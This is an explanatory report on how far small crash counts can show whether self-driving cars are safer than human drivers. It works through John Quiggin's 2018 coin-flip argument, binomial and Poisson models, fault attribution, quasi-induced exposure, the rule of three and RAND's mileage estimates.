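# Comparing self-driving and human crash counts: small numbers, shared software and fat tails

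## The question, and the argument from 22 crashes

An automated vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself without relying on a human to take over. Companies began testing such cars on American streets in the 2010s, and some now carry paying passengers in several cities. The usual way to judge their safety is to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Human drivers have a very long record with many crashes of every kind, but an AV fleet has a short record that may include only a handful of the crashes that matter most, or none. People still disagree about how much such a record can show. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, says its data already show that its cars make roads safer. David Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know".

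A January 2018 blog post by the economist John Quiggin, and the discussion in its comments, ran into most of the difficulties early. *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)* (Quiggin, 2018) started from a Los Angeles Times story, *GM drops the steering wheel and pedals for its self-driving Bolt* (2018), which reported that General Motors' test cars had 22 accidents in California in 2017, against five for all other companies combined. In a November interview, before the year's count was complete, GM's president, Dan Ammann, attributed the number of accidents to testing in a dense city and said that the company's cars were not at fault in any of them. The story linked to the accident reports, and in the copy of the post on his own blog, Quiggin told a sceptical reader that he had looked at some of them and found the claim about fault properly documented. According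 to Fortune (2017), GM's filings described six crashes in September in which other cars and a bicyclist hit its test cars, with no injuries or serious damage.

Quiggin then supposed that when an AV and a human driver collide, each is equally likely to be at fault. Fault in each crash is then like a coin toss, and the probability that the human is at fault in all 22 is $2^{-22}$, or 1 in 4,194,304. (The figure in the post is "about 1 in 10 million", a slip that does not affect the reasoning.) A result so improbable under the assumption of equal blame looks like strong evidence against that assumption.

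He claimed that AVs were much better than the drivers behind most crashes, and that those drivers should therefore let AVs drive for them. He started from the 80/20 rule of thumb, by which 20 per cent of drivers cause 80 per cent of crashes, and applied it again to the remaining drivers and crashes. That attributes 96 per cent of crashes to 36 per cent of drivers. (His own blog has this figure; the version on the group blog Crooked Timber has 4 per cent, which does not follow.) He allowed that the other drivers might be as good as an AV or better, and that AVs might be poor at defensive driving, which means limiting the harm when somebody else makes a mistake.

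### Al, Quiggin and the coin

A hundred comments later, a reader signing as "Al" objected to the coin-flip argument. Al pointed out that the cars in those 22 crashes all ran the same software, so whether it handles a situation well or badly, it will do the same in every car that meets that situation. Humans also fail in ways that recur whenever the circumstances line up. The 22 outcomes were therefore unlikely to be independent, and multiplying one half by itself 22 times was the wrong calculation.

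Al thought the clean record had two possible explanations. Humans might be more dangerous drivers on average, or the software could fail in some way that the test drives had not happened to trigger. Al assumed that every system has such a failure, and considered the choice between the two explanations an empirical question. Al wrote that "simple binomial probability reasoning is not at all helpful" for anyone looking for a fat tail. A distribution has a fat tail when rare, extreme outcomes make up a large share of the total, as a few great earthquakes account for much of the death toll from all earthquakes. Al said that AVs were probably safer than regular cars, but objected to the mathematics offered as proof.

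Quiggin called this a nice point but doubted that it mattered much. He restated his case without the coin. Let $p$ be the probability that an AV meets its failure route, and $q$ the probability that a human driver meets one, both for surroundings like San Francisco's. Al was right that $p$ is not zero. But Quiggin argued that an observer who sees 22 human failures and no AV failures should be pretty confident that $p$ is smaller than $q$, however one sets up the model.

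Al replied that Quiggin's high confidence held only under the assumption of one particular, normally distributed model. With a fat tail, it could be like someone's confidence in 2005 that subprime mortgages were not a risky bet. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit. While American house prices rose, a borrower in trouble could usually sell or refinance, so the loans looked safer than they were. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at the same time. A lender who had counted defaults during the good years would have underestimated the risk despite having plenty of data.

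Quiggin asked whether Al had in mind a failure in which large numbers of AVs crash at once. He said this would fit with rejecting independence, but he did not see how it would happen. If crashes were independent, he added, the central limit theorem would give a normal distribution over a large number of trials. Under that theorem, the sum of many independent quantities, none of which varies too wildly, approximately follows a normal distribution, a bell curve in which extreme totals are very rare. The two never discussed whether harm from crashes meets those conditions. Al did not reply, and the thread ended a few comments later.

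Quiggin wrote about self-driving cars again but did not return to the coin. In *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020) he conceded that delays had falsified his predictions, and in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) he called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature". Both posts are about how soon the technology would work, so neither settles whether 22 to nothing was good evidence. GM, which stopped funding its robotaxi programme in December 2024, was also too optimistic about the timing.

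### Which cars, and which crashes

The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses in its crash-reporting rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged in driving. This is driver assistance, and crashes at this level are outside the scope of this report. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a limited operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive, and anyone inside is a passenger. Level 5 has no such limits. "AV" here means Levels 4 and 5. The regulator's term, "automated driving system", also includes Level 3.

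GM's cars of 2017 are hard to classify under this scheme. GM was developing them for Level 4, but they had a backup driver on board, as Quiggin confirmed to a commenter. NHTSA's present definition would include them, because it covers prototypes with or without a safety operator. Gill Pratt, then head of Toyota's research institute, took a stricter view. He said in the story Quiggin was reading that testing Level 4 technology with a driver is not really testing it at Level 4. A backup driver may also prevent some of the crashes the comparison is meant to count.

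NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This definition includes many minor collisions. In 41 per cent of the collisions between vehicles, or involving the AV alone, that Waymo reported under the order, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

Police in the United States grade injuries on a five-step scale, which the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* sets out as follows:

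| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K, fatal | Death within 30 days of the crash |
| A, suspected serious | For example a broken limb, severe bleeding, paralysis, or unconsciousness on leaving the scene |
| B, suspected minor | An injury visible at the scene, such as a bruise or small cut |
| C, possible | Pain, limping or a claim of injury, with no visible wound |
| O, none apparent | No reason to think anyone came to bodily harm |

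States did not always define grade A the same way. The Federal Highway Administration's *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition* gave them until April 2019 to adopt a single definition, so older records of human crashes may not be comparable with newer ones.

Studies of self-driving cars mostly use three overlapping categories: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deploys, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The journal article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses these partly because 56.7 million miles provided enough data to test them statistically. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, but only 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death. At those rates, a human driver would have to cover about 18 times the distance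 to have as many serious crashes as injury crashes.

### Rates and two models for counts

Those last figures are rates: the number of crashes divided by exposure, which is the amount of driving in which crashes could have occurred, usually measured in miles. Counts alone can't rank companies by safety, because GM's 22 crashes, compared with five for everyone else, might reflect worse cars, more driving or harder driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives the same warning about the agency's public crash data, because companies need not report their mileage and the one with the most crashes may have driven much farther.

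Some miles are also harder to drive than others. GM reported that its automated cars made 1,462 left turns per 1,000 miles in San Francisco and 919 in the Phoenix suburbs, and that they encountered construction blocking the lane more than 18 times as often in the Bay Area.

Two probability models do most of the work in turning counts into conclusions. The binomial model describes the number of "yes" results in a fixed number of independent yes/no trials that share one probability. With $n$ trials and probability $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ yeses is

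$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If a fair coin toss decided fault in each of three crashes, the chance that the AV is at fault in none of them would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The chance that it is at fault in exactly one would be 3/8, because that one could be the first, second or third. Quiggin does the same calculation for $n=22$ crashes, with the AV at fault in $k=0$ of them.

Note that the trials there are crashes. Miles without a crash do not enter at all. To use them one needs the Poisson model, which gives the number of rare, independent events over an exposure when the rate is constant. Multiply the rate by the exposure to get the expected number $m$. The chance of seeing exactly $k$ events is then

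$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}.$$

Suppose a fleet's true rate is 2 crashes per million miles and it drives one million miles, so that $m=2$. Under the Poisson model, it has a 13.5 per cent chance of no crashes and about a 5 per cent chance of five or more, even though the cars are the same in both cases. The Poisson model approximates the binomial when there are very many trials and the probability of a crash in each is very small. If we treat each mile as a trial with a 2-in-a-million chance of a crash, the binomial formula also gives a 13.5 per cent chance of no crashes.

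Both models assume that trials are independent, meaning that once the underlying probability is fixed, knowing the result of one trial doesn't help you predict another. The chance that 22 separate fair coins all land heads is about 1 in 4 million, but if someone tosses one coin and writes the result down 22 times, the chance of 22 heads is one half. If Al is right, the GM crashes fall somewhere between these extremes, but his objection doesn't establish where.

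The Poisson model also assumes a constant crash rate, but it can still hold when the rate varies from place to place. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in a suburb, at 1 crash per million miles, and a million downtown, at 3 per million. If the crashes are independent, the total still follows a Poisson distribution, with 4 expected crashes and an average rate of 2 per million miles. That average applies only to this mix of driving, and if the whole fleet drove downtown, the rate would be 3 per million miles.

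### What the exchange leaves open

Other commenters on Quiggin's post had raised parts of the problem before Al did. One wrote that legal fault depends only on the last second or two before impact, so cars that drive slowly and upset the traffic around them could cause crashes and never get the blame. If so, the coin might not measure safety at all. Another asked how many crashes there would have been with humans in both cars. Answering that requires mileage, which the calculation leaves out. On Quiggin's own blog, a reader cited a 2017 paper by Favarò and colleagues in which AVs crashed about ten times as often per mile as human drivers, mostly in low-speed rear-end collisions. The answer also depends on which humans are compared, and on which roads. A third commenter suspected that the companies had picked routes their software already handled well.

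Al's objection raises the questions of how much we can learn from 22 crashes when one program drove every car, and whether we can learn about a rare disaster from any number of minor crashes. Both questions are harder to answer because the cars keep changing. GM planned to remove the backup driver and the steering wheel in 2019, and developers keep changing the software, so part of the crash record always comes from earlier versions of the car. Both men also had opinions before they looked at the count. Al already thought AVs were probably safer, and when the record is that short, a person's prior beliefs can still strongly affect their conclusion.

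## What a count of who was at fault can show

Setting aside Al's objection about shared software, Quiggin's coin calculation is enough to reject the hypothesis of equal blame, even if a few of the verdicts were wrong. Suppose the AV was really at fault in one of the 22 crashes. The chance that a fair coin gives the AV at most one fault is 23 in 4,194,304, or about 1 in 182,000. For at most six faults, the chance is still only 2.6 per cent, below the 5 per cent at which researchers customarily reject a hypothesis.

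Knowing that the AV's share of the fault isn't one half leaves open what it is. An upper confidence bound answers that as far as the data allow: it is the highest share that they do not rule out at a stated confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, find the share $s$ at which 22 clean crashes would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-s)^{22}=0.05,\qquad s=1-0.05^{1/22}\approx 0.127.$$

So the AV's share could be as high as 12.7 per cent, or about one crash in eight. An AV that caused one in ten of its crashes would still have about a 10 per cent chance of being at fault in none of 22. Mistakes in assigning fault also affect this bound more than they affect the rejection of a 50-50 split. If the AV was at fault in one of the 22 crashes, the bound rises to 19.8 per cent.

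### Crashes that other drivers cause

A share of fault is at-fault crashes divided by all crashes. It can be low because the AV seldom causes a crash, or because other drivers run into it very often. Let $a$ be the number of crashes per million miles that the AV causes, and $b$ the number that others cause by hitting it. Then

$$s=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=b\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

At the bound of 12.7 per cent, $a$ is 0.146 times $b$.

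To compare this with human drivers, we can consider only two-car crashes in which one driver is at fault. Every such crash between humans has one driver who caused it and one who didn't, so on average human drivers cause crashes and are hit by others at the same rate, $h$. If other drivers hit the AV as often as they hit a human, then $b=h$, and the AV causes at most 0.146 times as many crashes per mile as a human does. That would be a strong result in Quiggin's favour. But if they hit the AV ten times as often, the bound becomes $1.46h$, so 22 clean verdicts would be compatible with the AV causing about one and a half times as many crashes per mile as a human. If others hit the AV more than about seven times as often as they hit a human, the fault count can't show that the AV causes fewer crashes than a human.

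Was a factor of ten realistic? The reader who cited Favarò's paper on Quiggin's blog had it roughly right. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, counted 26 crashes in 1,088,453 miles of testing between September 2014 and March 2017, or about one every 42,000 miles. Their figure for conventional cars was one every 500,000 miles, so the ratio is nearly twelve. In 62 per cent of the AV crashes another vehicle ran into the back of the AV, mostly when the AV was stationary or barely moving. The AV was not at fault in 22 of the 26. (These are mostly Google's crashes. Only one of GM's from 2017 falls within the period.)

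The two rates don't count the same things, though. California required companies to report any crash that caused damage or injury, while the human figure comes from crashes reported to the police. The human figure also counts a two-car crash once, even though it involves two drivers. A person was driving in four of the 26 AV crashes.

Differences in reporting alone can greatly change the comparison between AV and human crash rates. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2015) looked at 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles, nearly all of them Google's, and judged from the crash descriptions that the AV was at fault in none. The AVs had 9.1 crashes per million miles, against 1.9 for conventional vehicles. Adding an estimate of unreported human crashes raised the human rate to 4.1, which cut the gap from nearly five times to a little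 over two. The 95 per cent confidence intervals then just overlapped, at 4.5 to 16.3 for AVs and 3.5 to 4.7 for conventional vehicles. In those years, a fleet judged to be at fault in no crashes still seems to have crashed more often per mile than human drivers, though by far less than a factor of twelve.

A rise in one kind of crash lowers the share of all the others, even if none of them has become rarer. Favarò and colleagues interpreted the large share of rear-end crashes as a sign that the technology was preventing other kinds. Their rates don't support this, because the ten crashes that weren't rear-end come to about 9 per million miles, compared with 2 per million for human crashes of all types.

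GM's test cars crashed much more often per mile than Google's. According to CDRinfo, a technology news site, GM's cars covered 131,675 miles in the 2017 reporting year and had 22 collisions in 2017, or about one every 6,000 miles. Waymo, formerly Google's project, had three. Consumer Watchdog, a group critical of the industry, puts Waymo's mileage in the state at 352,544, which works out to about one crash every 118,000 miles. GM had chosen busier streets, so this doesn't show that its cars were worse. The coin calculation leaves out mileage, so its result would have been the same if GM's cars had driven 13 million miles and had the same 22 crashes.

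### Who supplies the verdict

According to Fortune, GM's cars had been in 13 of the year's collisions by early October. One of the 22 collisions happened on 7 December, after Dan Ammann's November statement, so that statement cannot establish who was at fault in all 22. John Quiggin checked only "a couple" of the accident reports himself.

The companies write those reports, and GM itself cleared its cars of fault in the six September crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Says Driverless Cars Faultless in 6 Accidents in September* (2017). The run continued, with Insurance Journal (2018) reporting that GM's Cruise unit had been in 33 of the roughly 40 crashes since January 2017 and that none was listed as Cruise's fault in the state's records. However, a record with no finding of fault is weaker evidence than an independent investigation that cleared the car.

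The December crash shows how much a finding of fault can depend on who makes it. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt in San Francisco when the car began to change lanes to the left. By GM's account, the car gave up the manoeuvre because a vehicle slowed down, and returned to the centre of its lane. Nilsson, who had been riding between two lanes, which is legal in California, then moved into the centre lane, brushed the side of the car and fell. The car was doing 12 mph and the motorcycle 17. Nilsson sued, claiming that the car had suddenly veered back into his lane and knocked him down. Baron (2018) reported in *SF Motorcyclist Sues GM Over AV Crash* that the suit also claimed the backup driver had "commanded" the lane change with his hands off the wheel.

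The police report blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it wasn't safe. His lawyer disputed this and pointed to the same report's statement, described in *Blame Game* (Baron, 2018), that the backup driver had tried to grab the wheel and steer away just as the collision happened. Nilsson received no citation. GM agreed to a settlement in 2018, but a settlement is not an admission of fault.

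Both sides agree that the car started a lane change and abandoned it. If fault belongs to the last unsafe act before the impact, the police had a case against the rider. But Bruce Wilder, a commenter on Quiggin's post, called that a theory of traffic law and asked whether the car's sensing and signalling had been adequate. He argued that human drivers hesitate visibly when they change their minds, and that other people on the road look out for it. Wilder's question matters more than legal fault for predicting what will happen when there are many such cars. Reversing this verdict would not make a coin toss a plausible model of who was at fault, but it would raise the bound on the AV's share to the 19.8 per cent calculated above.

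Rear-end crashes raise a similar problem much more often. One commenter described a human tailgating an AV that lacks the skill to get away. When the AV brakes for a red light, the human runs into it and is officially to blame. Quiggin replied that the human would be to blame in reality too, just as if a person had been driving the car in front. Another commenter answered that a good driver watches the tailgater, slows early and taps the brakes first to flash the lights. Quiggin is right about blame, but the reply is about the number of crashes, which an AV can increase without breaking a rule. TTNews' *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* described human drivers in California repeatedly bumping into self-driving cars that would not exceed the speed limit or roll through a stop sign.

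Researchers from outside the companies have reviewed more recent crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They identified 159 that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They judged that the AV was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 23 of those, about one in seven. The count was 10 of 50 for Cruise and 10 of 89 for Waymo.

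These shares are well below one half, so the assumption that either party is equally likely to be at fault fails again. But Cruise's 20 per cent is above 12.7 per cent, which seemed to be the upper limit after the 2017 run of crashes without fault. The software and the selection of crashes had both changed by then, so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Some of the difference still probably comes from who judged fault. Even these judges relied on narratives that the companies had written, nearly all of them with parts blacked out.

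### Drivers who were not at fault as a measure of exposure

Missing mileage data was a problem for traffic researchers long before AVs. They may want to know, for instance, whether young drivers are especially dangerous on country roads at night, but nobody has recorded how far young drivers travel there. A method called quasi-induced exposure instead treats the not-at-fault drivers in crashes as a sample of the traffic. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* defines the measure as a group's share of the at-fault drivers divided by its share of the not-at-fault drivers. If young drivers make up 30 per cent of the at-fault drivers and 15 per cent of the not-at-fault drivers, the ratio is 2, which means they cause twice as many crashes as their presence on the road would predict.

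The method uses "clean" collisions, in which only one of the drivers made an error. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* states the central assumption that the blameless drivers in these crashes were involved by chance and so are representative of everyone driving at that place and time. The result also depends on assigning blame correctly, since each misjudgment puts a driver on the wrong side of the ratio.

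Researchers can test the first assumption to some extent. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* compared the blameless drivers in 90,467 two-vehicle crashes with those in 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. Blameless drivers in three-vehicle crashes should be closer to a random sample of traffic, so the assumption is more believable if the two groups look alike. The study based blame on the investigating officer's view of what each driver did rather than on traffic citations, which officers can issue or withhold for reasons other than fault.

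Quiggin's count can be recast as a calculation of this kind, using the ratio of at-fault to not-at-fault crashes. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each crash between two of them adds one at-fault driver and one not-at-fault driver. For the AV it is 0/22, with an upper bound of 0.146. This is the same as the earlier result for an AV that others hit as often as they hit a human. The method assumes that others do hit the AV that often, which is doubtful for any car whose driving style makes others more likely to run into it.

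### The method applied to driverless cars

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used the method on the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA (ADS means "automated driving system"). Removing duplicates and reports that didn't qualify left 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. The human crashes came from a national sample of police-reported crashes that ends in 2024, so only 828 of the AV crashes could be compared, 576 of them with no driver on board. A language model read the company's narrative of each crash and assigned the crash a type from the federal classification.

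Companies must report many bumps that no human driver would report to the police, so Jang filtered the AV crashes in two ways. One filter kept crashes that involved a tow, an airbag deployment, or a visible or more serious injury. The other kept crashes that would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Jang claimed a difference only if it appeared under both filters.

Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). The single-vehicle result is firmer. Where Jang could check the model's coding against other fields in the reports, the model had put too many crashes in this category, so correcting the error widens the difference. The coding of turning crashes can't be checked this way, and the difference disappeared when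 Jang instead counted every crash in which either vehicle was making a left turn or a U-turn and weighted the human crashes to match AV driving conditions.

Other apparent differences came from how fleets operate. Fleets tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even after a minor collision. This made backing crashes initially look ten times as common among AVs as among humans, since every AV backing crash had passed the severity filter only because the AV was towed. AV crashes also looked much less likely to injure anyone, and about 42 per cent of that gap was due to cars with nobody in them.

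A small share of one kind of crash may only mean that another kind is common, which is why Favarò's interpretation failed. For Waymo's single-vehicle crashes, rates per mile resolve this ambiguity. Teoh and colleagues found that its driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The coin calculation doesn't count this reduction, because a single-vehicle crash involves no other party who could be at fault.

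Jang's second result is the quasi-induced exposure ratio. In rear-end crashes that passed the severity filter, the driverless car was behind 0.121 times as often as it was in front (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. The result changed little when Jang changed the definitions. Without the dominant operator it was 0.143, but with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

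The ratio is based on which car struck the other, which is easier to establish than fault but isn't the same. Among the 53 front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought might merit a police report, the AV struck the other vehicle in 3, but they judged it a definite or possible primary contributor in 7. So in at least four crashes, an AV may have been mainly responsible even though it didn't strike the other vehicle.

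Jang also found evidence that the companies' wording affects the verdict. In 26 crashes, the points of contact recorded on the form showed that the AV had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which saw only the narrative and was told to ignore blame, agreed in just 7. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary model error, but Jang attributes it to how operators frame their accounts, and calculated the ratio from the recorded points of contact instead.

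The assumption about being hit could fail if AVs brake abruptly, which Jang acknowledges would make their ratio look better than it should. Jang argues that the data show no sign of this, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52 per cent against 65). This isn't very reassuring, because a car that brakes hard may be hit while it is still moving, so abrupt braking could produce the same figures.

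Mileage gives a better test of quasi-induced exposure. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues counted 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving a Waymo car. The Waymo ran into the other vehicle in 2 of them and was hit from behind in 13. Quasi-induced exposure would put Waymo's striking rate at 2/13, or 0.15 times the human rate. But other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 0.60 times as often per mile as they ran into human drivers (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 1.03). Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.09, the ratio the study found directly from miles. In this case the method made Waymo look worse than it was, the opposite of what critics of its braking would expect.

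The direct ratio is based on two crashes, and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.37. The figure for being hit depends heavily on Teoh and colleagues' judgement about which crashes people report, because they excluded 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes across all companies as too minor for a police report. Even so, Waymo's record from 2021 to 2024 is very hard to reconcile with the claim that others hit AVs ten times as often as they hit human-driven cars, which was at least arguable in 2017. The researchers could run the test only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage data.

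## Counting crashes against miles when there are few or none

A fleet that has never crashed has no verdicts about fault to count. Its evidence is the distance it has driven, and the Poisson model turns that distance into an upper confidence bound. If the true rate is $r$ crashes per mile, the fleet should have $rM$ crashes on average over $M$ miles, and its chance of having none is $e^{-rM}$. For 95 per cent confidence, find the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

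$$e^{-rM}=0.05,\qquad rM=-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996,\qquad r\approx\frac{3}{M}.$$

When a fleet has had no crashes, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its crash rate at about 3 divided by the miles driven. A million miles without a crash gives a bound of about 3 crashes per million miles, and ten million gives about 0.3 per million. The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a bound that holds, not the probability that this fleet's rate is below its bound, which would also depend on a prior.

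The rule is better known in medicine than in road safety. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a particular complication, the risk could still be 3 per cent. The 1995 paper gives the rule for more than 30 patients. The approximation is less accurate with fewer cases. For Quiggin's 22 crashes, it would put the upper bound on the AV's share of the fault at 13.6 per cent, compared with the exact bound of 12.7 per cent.

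### How far a fleet must drive without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far AVs would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a binomial trial. If $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a death, $n$ miles without a death give confidence $C=1-R^n$ that the fleet is at least that reliable. For 95 per cent confidence, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is about 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

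Comparing rates of more common events takes much less driving. By RAND's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would match the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

An online commenter had already done this calculation in 2009, using the 37,248 fatal crashes in 3.03 trillion miles of American driving in 2007. The result was 243.7 million miles, less than RAND's because the benchmark rate was higher, at 1.23 per 100 million miles. Fatal crashes are a better unit than deaths for this purpose, because two deaths in the same car are not independent events.

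### After the first crash

A real fleet won't stay at zero. If it has had $k$ crashes, the exact Poisson limit is the expected number $m$ at which $k$ or fewer crashes would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-m}m^j}{j!}=0.05.$$

With one crash this becomes $e^{-m}(1+m)=0.05$, so $m\approx4.74$. Dividing $m$ by the miles gives the upper bound on the rate. The third column below shows how far a fleet with a given number of fatal crashes must drive before its bound drops to 1.09 per 100 million miles. The last two columns show how often a safer fleet would pass by covering that distance with no more than that number of fatal crashes.

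| Crashes | Upper limit on expected number | Miles needed | Pass rate if half as dangerous as humans | Pass rate if one-fifth as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million | 57% | 98% |

The first fatal crash therefore adds 160 million miles to the distance the fleet must drive. The miles already driven still count, and each further crash adds a little less than the one before.

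Those pass rates are the test's statistical power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. Power is low for small fleets. A fleet with half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers would average 1.5 in 275 million miles, and it would pass the test, by having none, only 22 per cent of the time. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than humans would pass only 9 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 5 per cent for a fleet that is no safer. We therefore learn very little about whether a small fleet is safer when it fails the test.

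### Why RAND's other figures run to billions

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive if it were 20 per cent safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and had to show that it beat the human rate. Such a fleet will have deaths, and the test has to separate two rates that are close together. Call the human rate $H$ and the fleet's rate $\lambda$. The gap between the two expected counts, $(H-\lambda)n$, grows in proportion to the miles $n$. Random variation in the fleet's count grows more slowly, as $\sqrt{\lambda n}$. For 95 per cent confidence the gap must be 1.645 times the variation, so

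$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{H-\lambda}\right)^2\approx 5\text{ billion miles}.$$

Over 5 billion miles, the human rate implies 54 deaths and the fleet's rate implies 43. But the fleet's actual count is about as likely to be above 43 as below it, and the test fails if it is above, so the power is only 50 per cent. To raise the power to 80 per cent, Kalra and Paddock add a second term to the 1.645, which increases the distance to more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for their fleet of 100 cars.

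For a fleet that is only 5 per cent safer, the required distance is 215 billion miles. The gap is a quarter as large, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the distance goes up sixteenfold, plus a bit more because the fleet's death rate is higher. Kalra and Paddock point out that these distances are minimums, since the calculation treats the human rate as known exactly. That rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

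They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before selling the cars. That was right for a fleet of 100 cars, but Waymo did not wait for such proof and has since driven more than 200 million miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND's formula relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and argued that a fleet with between zero and ten fatal crashes typically needs only millions of miles. The objection is correct for large improvements, but it doesn't affect the 20 per cent example, where the fleet would have more than 40 deaths and the approximation works well. For a 90 per cent improvement and 80 per cent power, RAND's formula gives 70 million miles, but even no deaths over that distance would not be enough to show the improvement. The exact method gives 435 million miles.

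Young uses a variant of the exact method that counts only half the probability of the observed result. A fleet with no deaths still needs about 211 million miles against RAND's benchmark. Young's figure is in the millions and RAND's is in the billions mostly because the questions differ. A fleet with no deaths in 211 million miles has done much better than would be expected from a 20 per cent improvement.

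### Comparing two counts

So far the human rate has been a fixed number. When the human record is itself a modest count, for instance from the same streets in the same months, there is an exact test that uses both counts. Suppose AVs have $X$ crashes in $M_A$ miles, humans have $Y$ crashes in $M_H$ miles, and both are Poisson. Take the total, $N=X+Y$, as given. Then each of the $N$ crashes belongs either to the AVs or to the humans, and the number that belongs to the AVs follows a binomial distribution with probability

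$$\theta=\frac{r_AM_A}{r_AM_A+r_HM_H},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_H$ are the two crash rates. If the rates are equal they cancel out, and $\theta$ is just the AVs' share of the miles. A surprisingly low number of AV crashes for that share is evidence that the AVs crash less often.

This is a sound use of the binomial model if the crashes are independent. It resembles Quiggin's coin, except that the miles driven determine the coin's bias. His restated argument has 22 human failures and no AV failures. If AVs and humans had driven the same distance, the chance of that split under equal rates would be 1 in 4 million, and he would be right to think that AVs fail less often. If the AVs had driven a tenth as far as the humans, $\theta$ would be 1/11, and the chance of no AV crashes among 22 would be $(10/11)^{22}$, or 12 per cent. The result is significant at 5 per cent only if the AVs drove at least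 14.6 per cent as far as the humans, so Quiggin's conclusion depends on mileage even if we ignore shared software.

### The Uber death

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber, with a backup driver on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. People began dividing deaths by miles driven. Two weeks later Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objected to this on an engineers' mailing list. *Self-Driving Car Had a Fatal Accident* (Squair, 2018) reproduces his message in full. Ladkin wrote that the same calculation would have made self-driving cars the safest form of road use ever known on 17 March, and ten or a hundred times worse than human drivers by 19 March. He called this numerology and said that one incident is at best a datum.

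*Self-Driving Car Had a Fatal Accident* (Bishop, 2018), a reply on the same list, argued that the flip came from bad statistics rather than a lack of data. After a million miles with no deaths, we can be only 63 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per million, because a rate of exactly one per million would produce such a record with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. That was never enough to conclude that the cars were the safest transport ever. If a death happens in the next mile, the confidence falls to $1-2e^{-1}$, or 26 per cent, but we can still be about 60 per cent confident that the rate is below two per million. The 95 per cent upper bound rises from 3.0 to 4.7 per million, while the naive estimate goes from zero to nearly a hundred times the human death rate.

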